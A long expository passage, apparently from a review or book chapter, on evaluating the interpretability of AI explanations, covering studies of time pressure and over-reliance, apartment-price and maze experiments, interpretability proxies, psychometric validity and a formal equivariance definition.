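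The time a person spends on an explanation has at least three parts, though most experiments record only the total. The person has to read the words or picture, check whether the explanation fits the case and supports the output, and decide what to do. A loan officer may read "income too low" in a second, spend five minutes checking the applicant's payslips, and need another minute to decide whether to lend anyway. A shorter explanation would save this officer almost no time.

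### What slows people down

The 2018 experiments grew into a larger study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, by Lage, Chen and colleagues. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants used sets of rules that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables for an alien that was calm, or grumpy on a rainy day. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could change one feature at a time.

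Some rules used new concepts, which were recurring combinations of conditions. In an example from the earlier paper, an alien counted as "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news. Half of the rule sets with concepts named each concept and defined it separately, and the other half wrote out the full combination each time. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

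| Change to the rules | Extra seconds (medicines) | Extra seconds (meals) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts and defining them separately | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept therefore added as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. Going by the published p-values, the effects of extra lines and items remained significant after correction for multiple tests only for medicines, though the paper's text says this was true only for meals.

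The result for names is surprising, since a name makes the rules that use it shorter. Each name needed a line for its definition, but at about a second per line, the average of three such lines would account for only a small part of the 8 to 13 seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that the named version may have been harder to scan. A developer who shortens a set of rules by defining new terms could easily make it slower to use. The delay should be smaller for terms that are already cognitive chunks for the reader.

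People also took 4 to 16 seconds longer to check whether a recommendation fitted the rules than to work one out themselves, and 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed condition. This is partly due to the study's design, because people checking had to consider two recommended items, while people working out their own could give any correct answer. Still, the results show that checking a recommendation is not necessarily quicker than working one out.

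None of the changes to the rules had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants had no deadline, and the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed, so difficult rules mostly made them slower. The experiments show how much time each feature adds, but not which mistakes people make when they don't have that extra time.

### Working against a timer

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, added a timer to a harder version of the alien medicine task. Each alien had its own symptoms and rules, and participants chose one medicine for it. Two medicines were acceptable for each alien. The one that treated more symptoms earned a full mark, and the other earned half a mark.

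The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 70%. It explained each recommendation with an intermediate symptom that participants could verify from the rules, such as recommending tranquillisers because the alien had low blood pressure. There were four conditions:

- No help: participants solved the puzzles alone.
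- Advice first: the recommendation and explanation appeared with the puzzle.
- Advice second: participants gave an answer, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their mind.
- Mixed: each puzzle came with one of the other three arrangements at random.

Participants under time pressure saw one clock counting down the whole shift and another counting down 60 seconds for each puzzle. They could go past the 60 seconds, but the numbers turned red. In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the clocks. In the second, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with or without the clocks. Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people copied. Each cell gives the result without the clocks, then with them.

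| Experiment and condition | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: No help | 58% → 59% | 63 → 41 | – |
| 1: Advice first | 74% → 72% | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| 1: Advice second | 75% → 75% | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| 1: Mixed | 70% → 65% | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |
| 2: No help | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| 2: Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| 2: Advice second | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
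| 2: Mixed | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

In the first experiment, the rise in over-reliance when advice came first was not significant. People who had worked with the clocks kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared, which made the comparison less clear. In the second experiment, which avoided this problem, the rise was 18 percentage points (p = 0.008).

Under time pressure, all the groups with AI had similar scores, but the advice-first group was 14 seconds faster per puzzle than the advice-second group. At these speeds, a participant would finish about 15 puzzles and earn 11 points in ten minutes with advice first, compared with 11 puzzles and 8 points with advice second. Copying the advice more often would therefore be sensible for someone paid by the point.

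The extra copying lowered scores only slightly, partly because of how the answers were scored. Only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so an 18-point rise in over-reliance affected about 7% of puzzles, and some of those answers still earned half a mark. The same behaviour would be much more serious if the wrong medicine could kill a patient.

The best order also seemed to depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who copied flawed advice more and those who copied it less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavy copiers scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when it came second. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but people's over-reliance in the first half of the shift predicted their over-reliance in the second half. A system could therefore, in principle, learn which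 people should get advice second.

The study leaves a large gap in testing the original hypothesis because every recommendation came with the same type of explanation. The results show when to give advice to people in a hurry, but not whether the explanation helped them or whether a shorter or longer one would have been better.

### Which part of the decision is short of time

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow a model. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a case before answering from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of study time depended on the task. People generally kept their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to reconsider.

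Hurried people may settle for whichever answer they already have, which could explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one that Swaroop and colleagues found when advice came first. A short deadline could then make people over-rely on the AI's answer when they see it first, and ignore good advice when they have already answered for themselves, because changing their answer takes time.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether extra time reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and gave them 36 cases with the AI's predictions. In eight cases that participants had a good chance of getting right, the researchers had switched the AI's correct prediction to an incorrect one. Participants had 10,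 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early.

Participants rejected 48% of the switched predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10% however long they had, so the extra time did not just make people more contrary. The estimated effect of time is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. Participants saw no explanations, so the extra seconds gave them more time to think about the student.

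Giving people more time on every case slows the work, so Rastogi and colleagues tried giving them more time only where the AI was most likely to be wrong. In an experiment with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. A second group had the same limits and also saw whether the confidence was "low" or "high". Two more groups had the same average time per case, one with a constant limit and the other with the long and short limits assigned at random. The last group worked without AI and always had 25 seconds.

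Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five groups. The groups differed when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People with the targeted time alone got 37.5% of these cases right, hardly better than the 36.4% with a constant limit. Those who also saw the confidence label got 43.8% right. Rastogi and colleagues call the label an explanation, but it explains why people had more or less time, not how the model reached its prediction. They also had no group that saw the label with a constant time limit, so the label might have worked equally well without the extra time.

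People without AI, who also had 25 seconds per case, got 61.8% of the same cases right. Neither the extra time nor the label came close to undoing the effect of seeing a wrong answer first.

More recent evidence from medicine is similar but weaker. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024, final version April 2025), a pathology experiment, participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. Average reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1 like the weight of advice, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, across 280 estimates in each condition. Average confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5, so people may not notice that they are relying on the AI more. These are simple averages over all the estimates, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

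### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose, perhaps unconsciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. They can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the AI, or accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, checking wasn't much easier. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photograph of a meal takes about as much effort as guessing the total.

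They tested this in five studies, with 731 people in total, using mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit it named, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In the largest mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. People can solve a small maze with little effort even without the highlighted path, but in a large maze, following the path is far easier than searching for one.

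The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People over-relied more with the directions than with the highlighted path, and the directions did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. Comparing the directions with the highlighted path is most informative because both describe the same route and are equally faithful, so they differ only in how much work it takes to find the mistake.

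Making mistakes even more obvious helped further. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In a study of 114 people, over-reliance was also lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people could solve a maze with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

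Vasconcelos and colleagues set no deadline, but they paid a flat fee in most of the studies, so participants who checked slowly spent more time for the same pay. A deadline would presumably make slow checking even less worthwhile. If so, people in a hurry need an explanation they can check quickly, even if it is long. The highlighted path in a large maze was long, but a shorter explanation such as "exit B is correct because the path is clear" would have been useless for checking the answer.

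The mazes were an unusually favourable test, because anyone who followed the path could be certain whether the answer was right. Most explanations of machine learning models do not allow this. A loan officer can confirm in a second that an applicant earns £30,000, as the attribution indicates, but this establishes only that the input was correct, not whether the applicant will repay. The quick check might even increase over-reliance if the officer mistakes it for a check on the prediction.

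Checking AI output also takes time. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. They describe the "hidden work" clinicians do to verify outputs, deal with false alarms and document their reasons, which can use up the time the AI was meant to save. Yet of 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes, only nine mainly measured time or efficiency, while 39 mainly measured accuracy. The review lists time pressure as one reason clinicians may scrutinise AI output too little, and recommends testing how well their reliance on the output matches its correctness at different levels of time pressure.

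### Ten minutes of cases

Whether an explanation is worth reading depends on more than accuracy. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a user who accepts its answers spends 20 seconds on each case. Reading the explanation lets the user correct 60% of the system's errors, but doubles the time to 40 seconds.

In ten minutes, a user who skips the explanations finishes 30 cases and gets 27 right, while a user who reads them finishes 15. The system is wrong in 1.5 of those 15 on average, and the user corrects 0.9 of these errors, which leaves 14.4 cases right. Reading the explanations raises accuracy from 90% to 96% but nearly halves the number of correct decisions.

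If there are only 15 cases to decide, reading the explanations is clearly better, because the alternative is to get 13.5 right and have five minutes left over. If there is a queue, the answer depends on how bad a mistake is. Count one point for each right decision, subtract $k$ points for each wrong one, and count nothing for cases the user doesn't reach. Explanations are then better when

$$14.4 - 0.6k > 27 - 3k, \quad\text{or}\quad k > 5.25.$$

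Reading is therefore worthwhile if a wrong decision does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of prescribing a dangerous drug, but probably not of sorting customer complaints. Delay can also do harm. If each case left in the queue takes away a point, as it might when patients are waiting for urgent treatment, $k$ has to exceed 11.5 for reading to be worthwhile.

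Someone who only wants to make as many right decisions as possible in a fixed time can spend very little of it reading explanations. Explanations raise the share of right decisions from 90% to 96%, so the time per case can rise from 20 seconds to at most $20 \times 0.96/0.90 \approx 21.3$ seconds. The extra 1.3 seconds is about how much one more line of rules added to response times in Lage and colleagues' experiments. More reading time is justified when the system is less accurate. If it were right only 60% of the time, explanations would raise this to 84%, and each case could take up to 28 seconds.

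The calculation assumes that nobody abandons a correct answer because of an explanation. If users wrongly rejected even one in twenty of the system's correct answers, their accuracy with explanations would be 91.5%, and most of the benefit would be gone.

Users can treat cases differently. Suppose they read explanations only for the third of cases in which the system is least confident, and that third contains 80% of the system's errors. The average case then takes 26.7 seconds.

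| Explanations read | Cases finished | Right | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Least confident third | 22.5 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| All | 15 | 14.4 | 0.6 |

Reading selectively gives about 95% accuracy, which is most of the improvement, for a third of the extra time per case. If there is no penalty for unfinished cases, it is the best of the three policies when a mistake loses between about 3 and 12 points. It works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its errors and users check the cases they have time for. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study also had extra time for low-confidence cases, but they still usually agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

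## Why interpretability cannot be measured directly

Researchers can time users and count their mistakes, but no instrument measures how interpretable a model is. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) explain this by calling interpretability a latent property, one that nobody can observe and that researchers have to infer from what they can observe. Similarly, a coach can change an athlete's training but has to infer the effect on fitness from measurements such as running times, resting pulse or the weight the athlete can lift.

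Researchers can change factors such as the number of features a model uses, the design of the screen, or whether users see the formula. They can then measure outcomes such as how well people simulate the model, how closely they follow it, and whether they notice its errors. A change that improves one outcome may not affect another, or may make it worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test how each factor affects each outcome, and should decide what counts as interpretable from users' behaviour rather than the modeller's intuition.

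### Four experiments with apartment prices

They tested this with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway.

The model used either two of these features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or only a black box, which gave four versions. For all but one apartment, the four versions made the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

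In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, including a group with no model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict for an apartment, then saw the prediction $m$, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. If $u_m$ is the guess about the model and $u_a$ is the person's own estimate, then

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|.$$

A low simulation error means that the person understands what the model will do. Deviation is harder to interpret because whether it is good depends on how accurate the model is. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so a small deviation was good. The last two apartments were unusual, with one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. A large deviation was good for these because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, and so priced both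 far too high.

As the researchers had predicted, people simulated the visible two-feature model best. They simulated the visible eight-feature model worst, so seeing the weights did not help in general. On ordinary apartments, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely (p = 0.5).

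For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its excessive price than people who could not (p = 0.003), contrary to the common argument for transparency. For the two-bathroom apartment, people without a model made better estimates than people with a model of any kind.

New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The main results were the same, except that the difference in confidence disappeared.

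The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured weight of advice, which requires each person to make an estimate before seeing the model's prediction. In a pilot, people with the visible two-feature model made first estimates that were already close to its predictions, probably because they had learned its weights from earlier apartments. This would have distorted the measure, since their estimates had little room to move toward the predictions. The researchers therefore collected all 12 first estimates before they introduced the model. Weight of advice then did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Another group was told that the predictions came from a human expert, and followed them no more or less than people followed the hidden model's predictions.

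This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the large errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that pricing each apartment first had made participants notice the odd ones, while in the earlier experiments the weights had distracted people from them. People who simulated the model well may also have anchored on the high price they expected it to give.

The fourth experiment tested the suspicion about attention. It had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model and left out the simulation step. Half saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the excessive prices (p < 0.001 for both unusual apartments). With the warning, the difference was no longer significant.

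| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating the model | Visible two-feature model best | Visible two-feature model best | – | – |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | – |
| Correcting its largest error | Worse with visible weights | Worse with visible weights | No clear difference | Worse with visible weights, unless people saw a warning |

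Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. The evidence for this is decent but not conclusive. Based on the published test statistics, and assuming similar standard errors, the warning significantly narrowed the gap between people who saw the weights and people who did not for one unusual apartment (z ≈ 2.6) but not for the other (z ≈ 1.3). Two weights also seem unlikely to overload anybody. Perhaps a visible formula instead makes a high price look justified, because reading "$350,000 per bathroom" gives people a reason to accept it. The warning would counter that too, since it asked people to take the unusual combination into account.

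Visible weights did help the researchers find the error. They designed the unusual apartments after seeing in the formula how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom. They had time, expertise and a reason to look for faults, while the participants were trying to price apartments. The formula was therefore useful for auditing the model, although it slightly hindered the participants who used it.

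The results come from laypeople using one kind of model for one task, and doctors or data scientists might behave differently. Participants with the two-feature model could also see six facts that it did not use, so some may have thought it too crude to rely on. Still, one well-run counterexample shows that making a model easier to simulate does not always make it easier to correct.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

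The choice of test matters a great deal if the outcomes can diverge. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that evaluations relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives into three levels.

| Level | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded: real users, real tasks | Doctors diagnose patients with and without an explanation | The explanation helps these users with this task |
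| Human-grounded: people, simplified tasks | Laypeople predict a model's output from an explanation | People can use this kind of explanation for the simplified task |
| Functionally-grounded: no people, a proxy | A program counts the rules in a model | The model has fewer rules. It is easier to understand only if earlier experiments connected the two |

In an application-grounded evaluation, researchers measure whether people do their actual job better. For example, they might judge a system that gives homework hints by students' later test scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the system's explanations with ones written by people, which is a harder test than comparing them with no explanation.

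Human-grounded evaluations are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The apartment experiments are human-grounded because participants weren't actually buying or selling apartments.

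Functionally-grounded evaluations use a measurable quantity as a proxy for interpretability. They make sense when earlier experiments have validated the proxy, the method is still immature, or an experiment on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the claim should match the evaluation. For example, a developer who has only counted a model's rules can say that the model is smaller, but not that doctors will understand it.

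A realistic setting does not guarantee strong evidence. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays rules and several feature attributions side by side so that experts can see where they conflict. The paper places its evaluation closest to the application-grounded level because domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset, but only three experts took part. They found the tool useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust, though the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble linking the rules to the attributions. This feedback is helpful to a designer, but it doesn't establish how meteorologists in general would perform with the tool. A simplified experiment with several hundred people could support a firmer, though narrower, conclusion.

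Most papers seem to involve no users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned evaluation by people in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included such an evaluation.

This figure is almost certainly too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". The second list did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", a very common phrase. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested explanations on users. The true share depends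 on which papers count, but on either figure a large majority of papers offer no evidence from users.

The 128 papers also vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several used only two or three experts. Some simply asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable. Among the papers that mentioned evaluation by people but did not do it, one justification was that the model was explainable by design, an assumption that the apartment experiments call into question.

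### Where proxies fail

The most common proxies for interpretability measure a model's size. Guidotti and colleagues list the depth of a decision tree, the number of non-zero weights in a linear model and the number of conditions in a set of rules. These measures have no common unit, and Guidotti and colleagues call the comparison between a tree and a set of rules "very subjective".

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income and no late payments, and also anyone who has a guarantor and low debt. It refuses everybody else. As rules, this takes four conditions:

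- If income is high and there are no late payments, approve.
- If there is a guarantor and debt is low, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

A decision tree that makes the same decisions must test the guarantor and debt conditions in two places, once for applicants with a low income and once for those with a high income and late payments, so it contains six tests.

| Measure | Rules | Tree |
|---|---:|---:|
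| Conditions in the whole model | 4 | 6 |
| Most conditions checked for one applicant | 4 | 4 |
| Average conditions checked, if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The rules are simpler than the tree for someone who has to learn the whole policy, but the two are equally long for a loan officer who handles one applicant at a time. Guidotti and colleagues also mention differences that neither count captures. For example, a tree's layout shows which features come first.

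Size can mislead even within one type of model. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked 334 people multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas, such as which of four numbers was closest to a formula's output. They combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence into a score, and fitted a linear model to predict it:

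$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{na} - 4.5\,n_{nest}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, and $n_o$ is the number of operations. The last two terms count operations outside ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and how often one of these is nested directly inside another. The formula $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ has nine parts and a predicted score of 75.3, while $\sin(\cos x)$ has only three parts but a predicted score of 66.2.

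This proxy is better than most because it is based on people's answers, but it explained only about 55% of the variation across formulas not used to fit it, and it applies only to formulas. The respondents came mainly from universities and online communities, including a forum for mathematics enthusiasts, so the weights might be quite different for loan officers. Virgolin and colleagues also pooled questions about simulating a formula with questions about how its parts behave, assuming that both measure interpretability equally well. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that different measures can be pooled.

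Other proxies are meant to assess explanations rather than models. Faithfulness scores can disagree with one another, and scores for counterfactual explanations have little connection with users' opinions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) applied seven standard metrics to 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The metrics included how many features changed and how far the altered case was from the original. Then 167 people rated the explanations on five qualities, including how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were.

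Across all the explanations, six of the seven metrics had correlations below 0.1 with the combined rating. The seventh, which measures whether the altered case resembles training examples of its new class more than those of any other class, had a correlation of only 0.31.

The individual datasets gave contradictory results. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another, correlated negatively with some ratings in the mushroom dataset and positively with some in the obesity dataset. No metric correlated significantly with the ratings in the heart disease dataset. Combining metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations, and most of their statistical models predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average.

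They took the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But on their rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". Unless they reversed the scale before calculating, the correlations imply the opposite preference. Either way, the signs differ between datasets, which makes the measure less reliable as a proxy.

The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more and may have missed weaker ones. But a metric meant to replace human judgement should correlate strongly with it, and the study was large enough to detect a strong correlation if it held across datasets.

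Researchers who study the insides of networks sometimes use another proxy, agreement with experts' published explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that runs experiments on parts of a language model and describes what each part does. In one case, experts had described an attention head, a component that gathers information from other tokens (words or parts of words), as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42%. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored higher but been less informative about the model. The agent's own underlying language model also showed signs of having memorised published findings for at least one of the tasks.

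### What psychologists require of a latent property

Being latent does not put a property beyond measurement. Psychologists routinely measure anxiety or verbal ability, which nobody can observe either. They ask many questions and assume that each answer reflects the property plus some error. A confusing question or a tired participant can spoil one answer, but as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many questions. In the simplest version, the score on indicator $j$ is

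$$x_j = \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the latent property, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the indicator reflects it, and $\varepsilon_j$ is error. If the scores are standardised and the errors are independent, the correlation between two indicators is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Two good indicators with $\lambda = 0.8$ should therefore have a correlation of 0.64.

To justify a single score for interpretability, researchers would need both convergent and discriminant evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines convergent evidence as showing that measures of related things agree, and discriminant evidence as showing that measures of unrelated things do not. For example, a test of verbal ability should agree with other tests of verbal ability, and much less with a test of eyesight.

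In experiments on explanations, the measures that agree with one another are mostly people's opinions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants rated explanations on five statements and also tried to predict the model's outputs. The five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with one another, but at most 0.24 with prediction accuracy. If a single property explains the agreement among the ratings, each rating must have a correlation of roughly 0.85 with that property. Prediction accuracy would then have a correlation of at most $0.24/0.85 \approx 0.28$ with it, so the property would account for no more than about 8% of the variation in accuracy. Among participants whose explanations were entirely correct, the correlations between ratings and accuracy were somewhat higher, from 0.28 to 0.43.

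Two experiments with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, suggest that surveys can miss whether an explanation helps people. Participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reported satisfaction with placebic explanations, but tests of what they had learned were better at identifying explanations they could act on. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that participants could act on improved their scores, but survey answers did not differ significantly between those explanations, placebic ones and no explanation.

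High agreement among ratings can also be a reason to doubt them. Answers to Liedeker and colleagues' five questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1. They concluded that the questions reflect a single notion of perceived quality. But participants rated both whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, and a person can easily understand an explanation of a wrong prediction. Participants may have formed a general impression and answered every question from it.

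*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied explanations for identifying fake reviews. Its scales for different qualities were each internally consistent, but many correlated so strongly with one another that they failed the standard tests of discriminant validity. The paper therefore treats differences between the qualities as provisional.

The apartment results seem even harder to reconcile with a single latent property. If every outcome reflects $\eta$ positively, a change that raises $\eta$ should improve all of them, but revealing the weights of the two-feature model improved simulation and impaired error correction. A single property could still explain this if the weights increased understanding but also distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment gives this explanation some support, since a warning seemed to remove much of the harm. But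 error correction would then partly measure attention, and researchers would have to separate the effects of attention and understanding before using it to measure interpretability.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that psychologists also look for evidence that people reach their answers in the expected way. The broker who has watched hundreds of refusals would score very well on a test of simulation but would not meet this requirement.

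An interpretability score would have to describe a model, a person and a purpose together, whereas an anxiety questionnaire scores only a person. A company therefore could not label a model with a single interpretability score, the way carmakers label a car with a fuel economy rating.

Psychology's methods are more promising for narrower targets. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) develops a questionnaire to measure how well particular groups of users understand the features in a table of data. A bank could use such a scale to find out that applicants do not know what "revolving utilisation" means. Not knowing the term would prevent them from understanding the model, though the scale does not measure how well they understand the model itself. Researchers could also build and validate a test of whether loan officers notice a model's errors on unusual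 applicants.

Even a good test would not measure interpretability directly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that validation cannot show that any measure captures a latent concept perfectly, but it can show how the measure behaves against criteria the researchers have stated. For interpretability, choosing those criteria means deciding what the user needs to be able to do.

### Checking a formal definition

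Another response is to define interpretability mathematically and check whether a model meets the definition. Barbiero and colleagues call their criterion inference equivariance. A user can take two routes from an input to an answer. They can run the model and translate its output into their own terms, or translate the input into their own terms and work out the answer themselves. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes always lead to the same answer:

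$$\tau_Y\bigl(m(x)\bigr) = h\bigl(\tau_X(x)\bigr) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Here $m$ is the model, $h$ is the user's own reasoning, and $\tau_X$ and $\tau_Y$ are the translations of inputs and outputs.

In one example, a model receives two numbers describing a picture of a 0 or a 1 and returns one number. The user translates the first input as "it is a one", the second as "it is red" and the output as "it is even".

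| Picture | Model's input | Model's output | Output in words | User's own reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Red 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | Even | Not a one, so a zero, so even |
| 0 in another colour | (0, 0) | 1 | Even | Not a one, so a zero, so even |
| 1 in another colour | (1, 0) | 0 | Not even | A one, so not even |

The routes agree for all three pictures. If the user had translated both values of the first input as "it is a one", they would have called every picture odd, and the routes would have disagreed for the zeros.

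The equation has to hold for every possible input, so a complete check is impractical. A model with $D$ yes-or-no inputs has $2^D$ possible cases. A black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly say that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is commonly estimated at around $10^{80}$. Even so, a computer that checked a billion cases per second would need about 40 trillion years, and the user would have to answer every case as well.

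Researchers could test a random sample instead. If a user's answers matched the model's in all 300 randomly chosen cases, we could be 95% confident that they would differ in no more than about 1% of cases of that kind. Barbiero and colleagues allow for partial interpretability, so such an estimate fits their definition. But the estimate depends on which cases the researchers sample. A user might match the model on every ordinary apartment and still be surprised by its answer for one with three bathrooms and one bedroom. The sampled check is in practice a simulation experiment, and it has the same limits as other simulation experiments.

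Barbiero and colleagues' solution is to compress the input into a few concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, which a person could conceivably check. This works only if the concepts retain everything in the input that matters for the task and mean what the user thinks they mean.

Matching answers do not guarantee the second condition. In another of their examples, a model has an internal variable with the Latin label "unum" (one) that is active for pictures of zero, and one labelled "nulla" (none) that is active for pictures of one. If the translation swaps them back, the user correctly judges whether the digit is even, but someone who took the labels literally would have the meanings reversed. The 2026 paper by Barbiero and colleagues on symmetries therefore calls the ability to predict a model's output "essential (but not enough)" and adds other principles.

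That paper also shows that interpretability depends heavily on the user. In its example, a model's output is likely when exactly one of two conditions is true. A student who can reason only by adding up weighted conditions cannot reproduce this, because any weights that make each condition sufficient alone give an even higher total when both are true. A researcher who can also subtract from the total when both are true can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

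The definition makes this relationship precise, but it treats the user's reasoning $h$ as given. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, for some user and some translation. To apply the definition to a real loan officer, researchers would first have to know how that officer reasons. They cannot observe this either, so they would have to infer it from the officer's answers to test cases.
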